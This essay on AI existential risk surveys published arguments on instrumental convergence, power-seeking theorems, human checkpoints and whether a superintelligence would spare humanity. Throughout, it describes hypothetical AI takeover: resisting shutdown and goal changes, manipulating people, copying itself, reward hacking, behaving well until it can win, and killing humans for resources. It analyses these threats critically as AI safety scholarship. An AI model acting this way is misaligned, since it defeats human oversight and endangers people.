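The accumulative hypothesis is weakest in its claim that the damage adds up, because societies also repair themselves. They pass laws, replace failed institutions and get used to new technologies, and anyone who assigns this route a high probability must explain why repair would fall behind. Kasirzadeh's definition of an existential catastrophe includes permanent decline as well as extinction, so even good evidence for the hypothesis wouldn't show that everyone would die. But accumulated damage could also make a deliberate attack easier. A government that nobody trusts will struggle to persuade people to isolate themselves during an epidemic, and isolation was the main obstacle in RAND's pathogen scenario.

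### How far to trust a very small number

Somebody who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance has really calculated its chance on the assumption that her reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

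A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the same scrutiny as the top ones.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, perhaps by creating a black hole or turning the planet into "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary atoms into more of itself. Before the RHIC, an American collider, began work, physicists calculated that the risk from strange matter was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had even a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

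The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars have survived billions of years of natural collisions. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower still, at less than one in a trillion per year. The episode shows that expert safety arguments can contain serious gaps, but that correcting a gap doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

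Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody's reasoning is anywhere near reliable enough to support a figure that small, so the figure hardly matters. Ord and colleagues instead ask how confident one would need to be. Suppose that society will accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed has to be below about 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to claim this without substantial further argument.

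They did admire the structure of the analysis, which rested on three arguments. The first was that black holes would decay almost at once. The second was that stable ones would be very unlikely to be dangerous in a collider yet harmless in nature. The third was that, even if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that any such black hole would grow too slowly to matter. A critic would have to defeat all three. Feasibility studies of AI could use the same structure by identifying separate obstacles, each of which would stop an attack even if the others failed.

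Consider how the formula works for such a study. Analysts put the chance that an attempt would succeed at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that they have missed a route that would succeed 30% of the time. The overall chance of success is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.015

or about 1.5%, which is 150 times their own figure. Nearly all of it comes from the missed route. A 5% chance of having missed something may even be generous. The assessor in the earlier example still thought it about 17% likely that a workable route existed after a fairly thorough search had failed to find one. With that figure the answer is about 5%.

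The result is the chance that an attempt would succeed, and she must still multiply it by the chance of an attempt. She shouldn't assume that the chance of an attempt is the same whether or not the analysts missed a route. An attacker that has found a good route is more likely to cross its threshold for making an attempt, so attempts will be more common in the cases where the study was wrong.

An estimate very close to zero has almost no room to fall, so Ord and colleagues reject the objection that uncertainty could just as well reduce it. If a study put the chance of success at 10%, the same possible mistake would raise it only to 11%.

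A more serious objection is that the figures for the missed route are little better than guesses. If that route would succeed only 1% of the time, the answer falls from 1.5% to about 0.06%. Anyone can get a frightening result by choosing the right inputs, and without reasons for those inputs, the calculation only restates the mere-possibility argument in numbers. Ord and colleagues discuss an extreme version, the idea that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. Since nobody knows of a mechanism, *not* dropping it seems equally likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. AI differs from the pencil to the extent that people can describe what a missed route might look like and why a capable system could find it.

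The formula is therefore more useful for showing what an estimate depends on than for producing a reliable number. For example, it shows how much a second team could help. If that team had an independent 5% chance of missing the route and also failed to find it, the chance that both had missed it would be 0.25%, and the overall figure would drop to about 0.085%. Two teams with the same training who read the same literature would not be independent, so the second should include people who think about the problem differently.

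### Whether difficulty buys time

Some people accept that the difficulty will fall but expect humanity to notice and step in. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make this case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema. They argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and that a superintelligent system would presumably realise this and want to preserve people. It could do without them only if the whole economy were automated, from mining to chip-making. They expect this to take a long time, with each major step serving as a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint. They accept that extinction is possible but think it too unlikely to be a global priority.

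This argument is better than one that only appeals to difficulty, because it names events that people could watch for. Its weakness is that people who are able to intervene may not do so.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the checkpoints into those before and those after somebody builds a superintelligent system. They have little faith in the later ones, because such a system could make money on the financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the earlier checkpoints more promising, but these require people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either will happen, since new models often have abilities that nobody predicted, and companies under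 competitive pressure have reasons to play down the risks. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in 2023.

Their case against the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining superintelligence as better than people at virtually everything that takes thought. But a system could outthink people and still be unable to keep a power station running, and RAND's team listed the ability to operate without human maintenance among the requirements for exterminating humanity.

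Richards and colleagues therefore make a strong case about near-term extinction but a much weaker one about takeover. A system that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, but also to control them, and it could pay or deceive them into doing the work. Richards and colleagues suggest countering manipulation with better education and software, as companies already do with phishing emails. This would help, but a system wouldn't need to fool everybody, because most of the people who maintained its power supply would only have to keep doing their ordinary jobs. After a takeover, the remaining checkpoints would be worthless because people would no longer decide whether to automate the rest of the economy.

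The failed pause of 2023 is only one episode of evidence about the earlier checkpoint, and laboratories might behave differently after a serious accident. The Zero Energy test gives more recent but mixed evidence about whether people recognise danger in time. AISI noticed the new ability, and the National Cyber Security Centre promptly told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. But the test was beaten the first time AISI used it, though the institute had expected it to hold out. Engadget's report describes public versions of the same models, with guardrails against cyberattacks, as already existing, so the warning came too late to affect whether OpenAI built them.

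Several checkpoints help only if they would fail for different reasons. A company that ignores one warning because it fears a competitor will probably ignore the next one too. An assessor should lower her estimate because of a checkpoint only if she can name somebody who would see the warning and have the power and motive to act on it. This is fairly easy with nuclear weapons, because governments control them and have strong reasons to keep control. It is much harder with the automation of the economy, where thousands of firms would each replace a few more workers for ordinary commercial reasons and none of them would control the total number replaced.

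## Whether a harmless way to reach a goal will be the one taken

A system that could defeat humanity might not need to do so to reach its goals. Cappelen and colleagues imagine one that cares only about obscure mathematical questions, which it can study without dealing with people, and another that wants to explore space and leaves humanity behind on Earth. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that a system somewhat cleverer than people would trade with them, selling its work much as a household sells its labour instead of building up a private stock of technology.

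These are all versions of the argument from a harmless path:

1. The system has some goal.
2. It could reach that goal without seriously harming anyone.
3. Therefore it will not seriously harm anyone.

The conclusion also requires the premise that the system will choose the harmless path over every harmful one open to it. The system might have a reason to choose a harmful path, which could be quicker or surer, or bring it more of what it wants. People tend to leave this premise out because it seems obvious that nobody does harm for no reason. In the case of trade, Grace points out that the pay for a system's work would probably go to its owners. This would stop the system from growing rich, but it also means that the system would gain little by trading, so its ability to trade hardly explains why it would prefer to.

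The word "reach" in the second premise is also a problem, because some goals can't be completed. A system that has to buy a quart of milk is finished when the milk arrives, but a system that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always calculate more, and a harmful path may give it more digits than a harmless one. In a passage that Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom argues that such a system would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats, and that people are certainly resources and may be threats. For open-ended goals, the second premise would have to be that the system could get just as much of what it wants without harming anyone, which is much harder to defend.

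### The same mistake in reverse

People who expect a catastrophe can make the mirror image of this mistake:

1. The system has some goal.
2. It could get more of what it wants by seriously harming people.
3. Therefore it will seriously harm people.

Thorstad (2026) gives a counterexample in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

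Thorstad applies this to a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. A badly stated goal could make a horrible path the fastest one, but the system takes that path only because Russell has imagined it choosing by speed alone. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and got the reply that it would not consider infecting people and would aim to save lives. The model can therefore explain what is wrong with the plan, but this is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do, since a system could explain why an act is wrong and still do it.

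Both mistakes are easy to find in a text because "could" in the premises becomes "will" in the conclusion. To fix either one, the author has to give a reason why the system would prefer one path to the other.

### What decides between the paths

Suppose a system has to finish a long calculation by Friday and needs more computers. It could rent them, or it could break into somebody else's.

Whether a system takes a harmless route depends heavily on its goal. If the rented machines will do the job by Friday, the break-in gains nothing, but a system whose goal is to do as many calculations as possible, forever, could always use more machines. Short deadlines count against elaborate schemes. In Gallow's example, a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery. Grace makes the same point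 about a chess player who cares most about her current timed game and so shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve her chess. However, a tight deadline rules out only slow schemes, and it can make a quick, harmful shortcut more attractive, as in Russell's story.

A constraint can be a penalty that the system weighs against gains, or an absolute prohibition. If a system assigns a break-in a penalty of 100 and each extra computer a value of 1, it will rent computers when stealing would bring it 80 more, but steal them when stealing would bring it 200 more. Under an absolute prohibition, it would never break in, however many computers it could gain. Thorstad calls the dangerous case "rapid swamping", in which a system values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. A system with a mild dislike of harming people might therefore behave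 well for years, then change course when the potential gain became large enough.

Renting takes money and breaking in risks discovery, so better security makes the harmless path more attractive even to a system with no scruples. Gallow argues that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can say how serious an action's drawbacks are for a system without assuming something about its desires. Gallow therefore objects to the common assumption that harmful means would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent system.

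The system also has to think of a plan before it can choose one. If it takes the first plan that looks good enough, it will probably rent computers, since that is the ordinary way to get them. This protects people only while renting works. If the rental company turns the system down and it keeps looking, it may eventually think of the break-in, and a better planner will think of it sooner.

Training shapes all of this, sometimes in ways the trainers didn't intend. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations, and he is probably right about errors like the one with the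 keys. The tomato error is more worrying, because trainers who check only whether the calculation was finished by Friday will reward a successful break-in just as much as honest renting.

### Why relentlessness matters

Bostrom's claim that even a calculator of pi would have reason to treat people as threats or resources assumes a particular kind of agent. A *utility maximiser* always does whatever best serves a single, fixed scoring of outcomes. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. They could both be satisfied with a world of red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, each has a reason to take the energy that the other needs. Two harmless-sounding goals have led to a conflict because neither person ever has enough. (Grace makes exceptions for maximisers that are easy to satisfy or that care only about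 the near future.)

Nothing in the physical world maximises perfectly, because the calculations would take too long. Grace describes a spectrum of systems that begins with a thermostat. Further along is a device that also opens and closes the windows, and at the far end is one that keeps a room at 68 degrees by paying for research, influencing the culture and building a vast mining empire. She thinks many useful systems could stay near the mild end, reliably bringing something about in familiar circumstances without searching for strange new ways to do it. Such a system might run Walmart's business planning, but it wouldn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because it wasn't designed to do that kind of thing.

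If Grace is right, most goals lead to serious conflict only when pursued by relentless maximisers, so anyone who forecasts conflict has to show that developers will build something close to one. Developers have some incentive to do so, because customers want to hand over an objective and have the system work out the rest. But a system that pursues the objective too single-mindedly will give customers unpleasant surprises long before it threatens humanity, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Grace concedes that firms would still accept more single-mindedness than is good for society, because other people would bear part of the harm.

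Part of Grace's account is now out of date. She described a possible economy in which most of the demand was for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Unlike those systems, the models that solved AISI's hardest hacking test had to find their own way to an objective over many hours. That is still far from wanting unlimited resources, since the models were pursuing a finite task that AISI had set them.

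### From useful to pursued

The theory of instrumental convergence began with informal arguments by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Their lists of useful means include survival, resources and, less obviously, keeping one's present goals. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that changing a system's goal from making as many paperclips as possible to making as few as possible would lead to fewer paperclips, so a system with the original goal has a reason to prevent the change.

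Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence, and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe requires:

- Certain means would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
- They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

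Omohundro and Bostrom make a good case for the first claim, but it doesn't imply the second. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. The third claim goes much further. Thorstad, like many people, hopes to receive his salary every month, but far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

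The informal case therefore identifies motives a system could have for harming people, who could get in its way or have things it could use. It doesn't establish how strong those motives would be.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced some of this informal reasoning with proofs. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process. An agent moves between a finite number of states, each state carries a reward, and rewards in the distant future count for less. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that earns the highest possible total. They define the power of a state as

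Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for state s, and V(s) is the most reward an agent starting there could earn. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, is higher for an agent that cares more about the future. The average is over the different rewards the agent might have, so power in this sense is the ability to do well across many possible goals.

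In their simplest example, the agent's first move takes it into a room on the left, a room on the right, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that if any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least half of the shuffles for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise this to at least three-quarters. There are four states in which the agent can stay for ever, including shutdown, so shutdown can be the best of them in at most a quarter of the shuffles. The share may be far smaller in a richer environment. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

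The proofs are sound, but they depend on how the model represents the world. The original proofs concern agents that choose perfectly, although Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to policies learned through training. The original proofs also treat shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, and the simple example includes nobody for the agent to harm. Turner and colleagues say they are extrapolating when they suggest that optimal agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The threat to people depends on that conjecture, which they haven't proved.

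Thorstad's first objection is that resistance to shutdown matters mainly at a later stage of the argument. It helps explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why a system would try. The objection is fair when applied to takeover. But a system could still hurt the people trying to shut it down without wanting to take over, so the theorems are better evidence for limited harm than for catastrophe.

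He then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states in which the agent can stay, and the two rooms have three, then about 97% of the shuffles make it best to enter Dreamland. If this result predicted how agents behave, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make dangerous systems safe. Someone could reply that a clever agent would recognize the trick and treat counting sheep as much the same as being switched off, but that reply gives up the idea that the number of states predicts what an agent will do.

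Thorstad's best objection is to the shuffling of rewards. He would value helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Under most rearrangements of those four numbers, a crime has the highest value. But his upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random, so this doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, and adding more possible crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous. Similarly, the share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a trained system will avoid it.

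This leaves the probability open. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need only a modest capacity for moral learning to conclude that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. That is a claim about what training produces, so counting reward functions can't support it or its opposite.

### When nobody knows the goals

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that nobody can predict a superintelligent system's desires. He imagines such a system, Sia, that acts rationally on desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

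When Sia has more options, or makes a series of choices, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that will give her more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the bias towards keeping desires in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. For example, if Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

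Two opposing biases affect whether Sia seeks power. A first step that opens up many later choices belongs to many possible plans, which makes Sia more likely to take it. But those plans are also less predictable, which makes her less likely to take it. When a reader raised a particular case, Gallow said in *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online discussion of a draft, that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

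Gallow concludes that these biases don't make existential catastrophe the "default outcome" of building a superintelligent system, as Bostrom had suggested. But his results aren't very reassuring about harm, because he also proves that Sia, whose desires are random, will choose any given one of n options with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If she has four options and one would disempower humanity, the probability that she chooses it is at least 12.5%. With 20 options, the bound falls below one in 500,000, so it depends heavily on how finely one divides the options. Showing that Sia is safe would take evidence that her desires are not random, and Gallow sets that question aside.

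In a paper that is partly a reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, Tarsney defends a limited form of the claim that agents seek power. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and something more. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually qualifies, because an agent that stays alive can do nothing and still get roughly what its death would have led to.

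Most real choices involve trade-offs, and the theory often gives no answer for these. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers A, which guarantees a good result, while B gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that would be happy with just one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So without knowing what the agent wants, we can't say which option it will take. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose.

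The exception is a position close to absolute power, from which an agent could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that almost any maximiser would be drawn to such a position, unless its other prospects were already very good or the attempt would require giving up too much. If future systems live in a crowded world where no agent can come close to such a position, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

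An agent may be able to gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could have any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks it plausible that power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves others to work out when an agent would have reason to disempower its rivals. Even then, it might not need to kill them. People who could no longer resist would not be a threat, which would remove one of Bostrom's two motives for harming them. The other would remain because they would still be using resources that the system might want.

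### Conflict without destruction

In *Defending Alignment*, published in the journal Philosophy of AI, Svarc argues that even if an AI system's goals conflict with people's, the result might be no worse than the ordinary conflicts of the present world. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that companies will build AI workers to help them against their competitors, and that these systems will therefore come into conflict with people. Svarc answers that countries also make long-term plans, favour their own citizens and quarrel with others, but nobody could conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. To support that conclusion, one would have to describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people in charge of them.

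Svarc also denies that wanting some power means wanting ever more of it. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but more power is not always in his interest. The argument for catastrophe requires that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be the system's best way to achieve them, all things considered, even if this destroyed humanity. He finds no defence of that claim in the original paper.

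Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with the general point but reply that the comparison with countries fails in two ways. First, countries keep the peace through deterrence, which works only if each can do the other serious damage, and people may have no way to threaten a vastly more powerful system. Second, they are considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think countries, too, might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

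Deterrence doesn't fully explain peace. Liechtenstein gave up its army in 1868 and could hardly have deterred anyone since, yet its neighbours have left it alone. One reason is that other countries would object to an invasion, but such objections wouldn't help against a worldwide takeover. Svarc's comparison works best for a world in which many systems and governments restrain one another.

The probability of destruction depends heavily on the time horizon. A chance of one in 2,000 each year comes to about 1% over 20 years and about 78% over 3,000, if the yearly chance never changes. But a powerful system that had spared people for five centuries would probably be the sort that spares people, and its yearly chance of destroying them would look much lower than it did at the start. A probability taken from an argument about millennia shouldn't be applied to the next few decades.

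Cappelen and colleagues also describe conditions that could lead a system to choose a harmful path. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. A desire for survival or power would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. They calculate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the system seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe follows if both are true. With invented figures of 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is 3%.

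Most of the dispute is about how much the argument has to show. Svarc is right that nobody has derived the destruction of humanity from instrumental convergence. His opponents answer that they never tried to, and that the argument only has to lower the estimated chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. Three points would be enough for that, but far too little to justify saying that a powerful system *will* destroy humanity.

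### If one system leaves, developers build another

Suppose the argument from a harmless path is right about one system, which flies off into space without hurting anybody or taking much with it. Cappelen and colleagues expect the AI companies to go back to work. The companies would have lost a product but seen nothing frightening enough to make them stop, so they would try to design a successor that stayed and did something useful. They would respond the same way to a system that ignored its customers and studied mathematics.

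One harmless departure therefore isn't enough, because the argument also has to hold for the system's successors. If each of 20 systems had an independent 95% chance of leaving people unharmed, the chance that all 20 would do so would be only about 36%. Copies of a single design would add little risk, but developers wouldn't copy a system that had left. They would change the indifference that had made it harmless, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence about how the next one would behave.

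Svarc accepts that indifferent systems would face pressure, but he argues that their replacements would not be deadly, because developers have a much stronger incentive to avoid building anything that wants to destroy humanity. This is a good reply when developers can see the danger. But neither developers nor their customers would have a reason to reject a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

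The reply also loses the most appealing feature of the original argument, that people would be safe even if the system's values were not right. An indifferent system leaves people unharmed because it has no dealings with them, but a system that stays and works among them will have many chances to gain by harming them. They will be safe only if its training has given it a reason not to.

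## What it would cost a powerful system to spare humans

The more a system stood to gain by harming people, the stronger a reason it would need to spare them. A farmer who finds a lapwing's nest while ploughing, for example, would lose a few pence' worth of barley by driving round it. He'll drive round it if he likes birds even a little, or if he expects a fine for destroying the nest. But if he doesn't care about birds and nobody is watching, he'll plough straight on to save the few pence.

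A system powerful enough to decide whether people live would face the same comparison. It spares them if

w + k ≥ g

Here g is what the system would gain by not sparing people, k is the expected loss from the conflict this would start, and w is the weight the system gives to human survival. All three are simplest to measure as shares of everything the system could ever obtain.

If the system places no value on human survival (w = 0) and expects to lose nothing by attacking (k = 0), it kills people for any gain, even a trillionth. If w is one in a million and the gain from killing people, g, is one in a billion, it spares them because it values their survival at a thousand times that gain. If w is zero but an attack carries a 5% risk of losing everything, k is 0.05 and the system spares people for now. Once it can win without risk, k falls to almost nothing, and a gain of one in a billion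 is enough for it to kill them.

The argument from a harmless path amounts to the claim that g is zero, or near enough. Two of the quantities can also be negative. A system that wants people dead has a negative w, and one that needs their work has a negative g, because it would lose by killing them. (A system under an absolute prohibition doesn't make the comparison at all, and a badly confused one may get it wrong.)

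### A small cost still needs a reason

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' argument that the solar system is so big that a superintelligent system would have no use for Earth's share of it. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so a system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Arnault could easily send you $77, but Yudkowsky's point is that whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on how rich he is.

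If a system did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter either. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone alive. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food takes far more light energy than people get from eating it.

Arnault was an awkward example. A commenter on *The Sun is big* pointed out that he has given tens of millions to charity, so anyone who predicted that someone so rich would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others replied that he gives to causes he has chosen, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and not to whoever asks. Asking to keep what one already has is also different from asking for a gift, and people would be asking for only one Earth. But another commenter observed that a superintelligent system might have thousands of predecessors,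 each of which could make a similar request.

All these replies are about w, and none refutes Yudkowsky's narrow point that needing few resources to spare Earth doesn't give a system a reason to do it. His title makes the stronger claim that superintelligent systems *will not* spare Earth. To support that claim, he would have to show that w + k is less than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which an analogy with a billionaire can't do.

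He also assumes a system that always seeks more energy, the relentless kind of agent discussed earlier. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which competes for every pawn but has no feelings about them. Somebody could write a version that gives pawns away once a win is certain, but he thinks it would be no simpler to build.

### What the system would gain

Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), lists energy among the things a completely indifferent system could gain by destroying humanity. He recalls, from a calculation he hadn't checked for years, that burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun would supply far more over time, but the system could use both sources, provided that harvesting the living world took less energy than it yielded. Extra energy early on would also let the system expand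 sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise recede out of range.

His other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligent system might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this.

In a comment on Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI system could increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion by killing people. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, because keeping Earth habitable would delay the system, probably by closer to a month than a year. He thought people were more likely to die from pollution caused by very rapid industrial growth than from a Dyson sphere. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes on deaths after a takeover, expects a delay of less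 than a month, which would lose the system well under a billionth of its eventual resources.

Christiano thought the security gain was just as small for a very powerful system. He argued that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the same discussion, added that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with people's own bodies.

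Much of the disagreement over what a system would give up by sparing humans is about timing. A system that controls the solar system has the resources for Shulman's guards, but one that has only just escaped from its makers does not, and a rival built six months later could be fatal to it. Soares expects a single system to gain a decisive lead so fast that this weak period is short, while Christiano expects longer struggles, in which a few days' advantage could decide which AI system ends up with most of the resources. Killing people gains the system least in the fast takeover that Soares expects.

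Soares and Greenblatt disagree much less about a system that doesn't care about people at all. Soares wrote his post only to explain why such a system would kill people, and he acknowledged that the case for human extinction also requires the premise that real systems won't care about people at all. Greenblatt agrees that a system with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them.

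### Whether it would care even slightly

If g is a billionth, a very small w is enough. Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, a 2024 collection of the exchange, reprints his fuller argument. He thinks people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures, including cows. People are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will be a million times less kind. Developers also train these systems to imitate people, in settings where kindness is an advantage. He concedes that enough training in cases where kindness was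 a serious handicap would remove it.

Soares doubts that people have the kind of kindness this argument depends on. He might spend $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. A farmer with a mild fondness for birds might likewise clear out the lapwings to make room for nightingales. Soares also asks what a system devoted to satisfying a baby's wishes would do about the baby growing up. He thinks few of the many ways of caring about weaker creatures would leave people alive and recognisable.

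One example is weak evidence, but Christiano is right that nobody has shown human kindness to be a fluke. The case of cattle is less encouraging. People care about cattle a little but still kill hundreds of millions of them a year because they value beef more. A small weight w on others' survival protects them only if killing them would bring an even smaller gain.

Readers of the Redwood Research notes raised a subtler difficulty. One of them values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and he spends his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1% of it toward apples. Similarly, a system that cares slightly about people might not give up a small share of its resources for them, because a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy.

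Suppose, adapting figures from another reader's comment, that a system counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people is then as bad for it as losing eight million stars. It would give up the Sun to save them, but it would kill them all for a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. The more usable resources the universe contains, the smaller the system's w becomes as a share of the total.

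Greenblatt replied that he means a willingness to give up a small share of resources, however rich the system is. He finds this motive fairly natural, since even people who take a calculating view of ethics probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. He may be right, but this assumption is more demanding than the phrase "caring slightly" suggests. He accepts that a system that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would have no such motive.

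A system might also keep people alive because somebody else would offer it something in return. Greenblatt suggests this could be aliens that the system might later meet. It could also be civilisations that the system could never contact but whose preferences it could predict and might satisfy in the expectation of similar treatment (acausal trade). He gives this reason more weight than kindness. It requires trading partners who want people to go on living, not merely a specimen or a recording, and nobody has any evidence about what distant civilisations want.

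### What counts as being spared

The ways of keeping people alive that take the fewest resources would leave them with greatly diminished lives. Greenblatt says that a system only weakly motivated to spare humans might boil the oceans and house people in shelters, or scan their brains and run the copies as software. He estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the system's resources, and that keeping only the copies would take closer to a trillionth.

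A forecast of human survival depends partly on whether a copied person has survived, which is a philosophical question. Greenblatt counts copying as death unless the person agrees to it or would be content with it after reflection. Soares expects that most futures in which people continue in some form would involve something he would call death, such as an AI system selling stored minds to aliens. Some of Greenblatt's readers thought many religious people would find such an existence worse than dying.

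Suppose two forecasters agree that there is a 20% chance that a system will copy everyone without asking. If only one of them counts this as death, their estimates of the chance that everyone dies will differ by 20 percentage points, even though they expect the same events. More evidence about AI won't resolve this difference, because it comes from disagreement about what counts as death.

### How many would die

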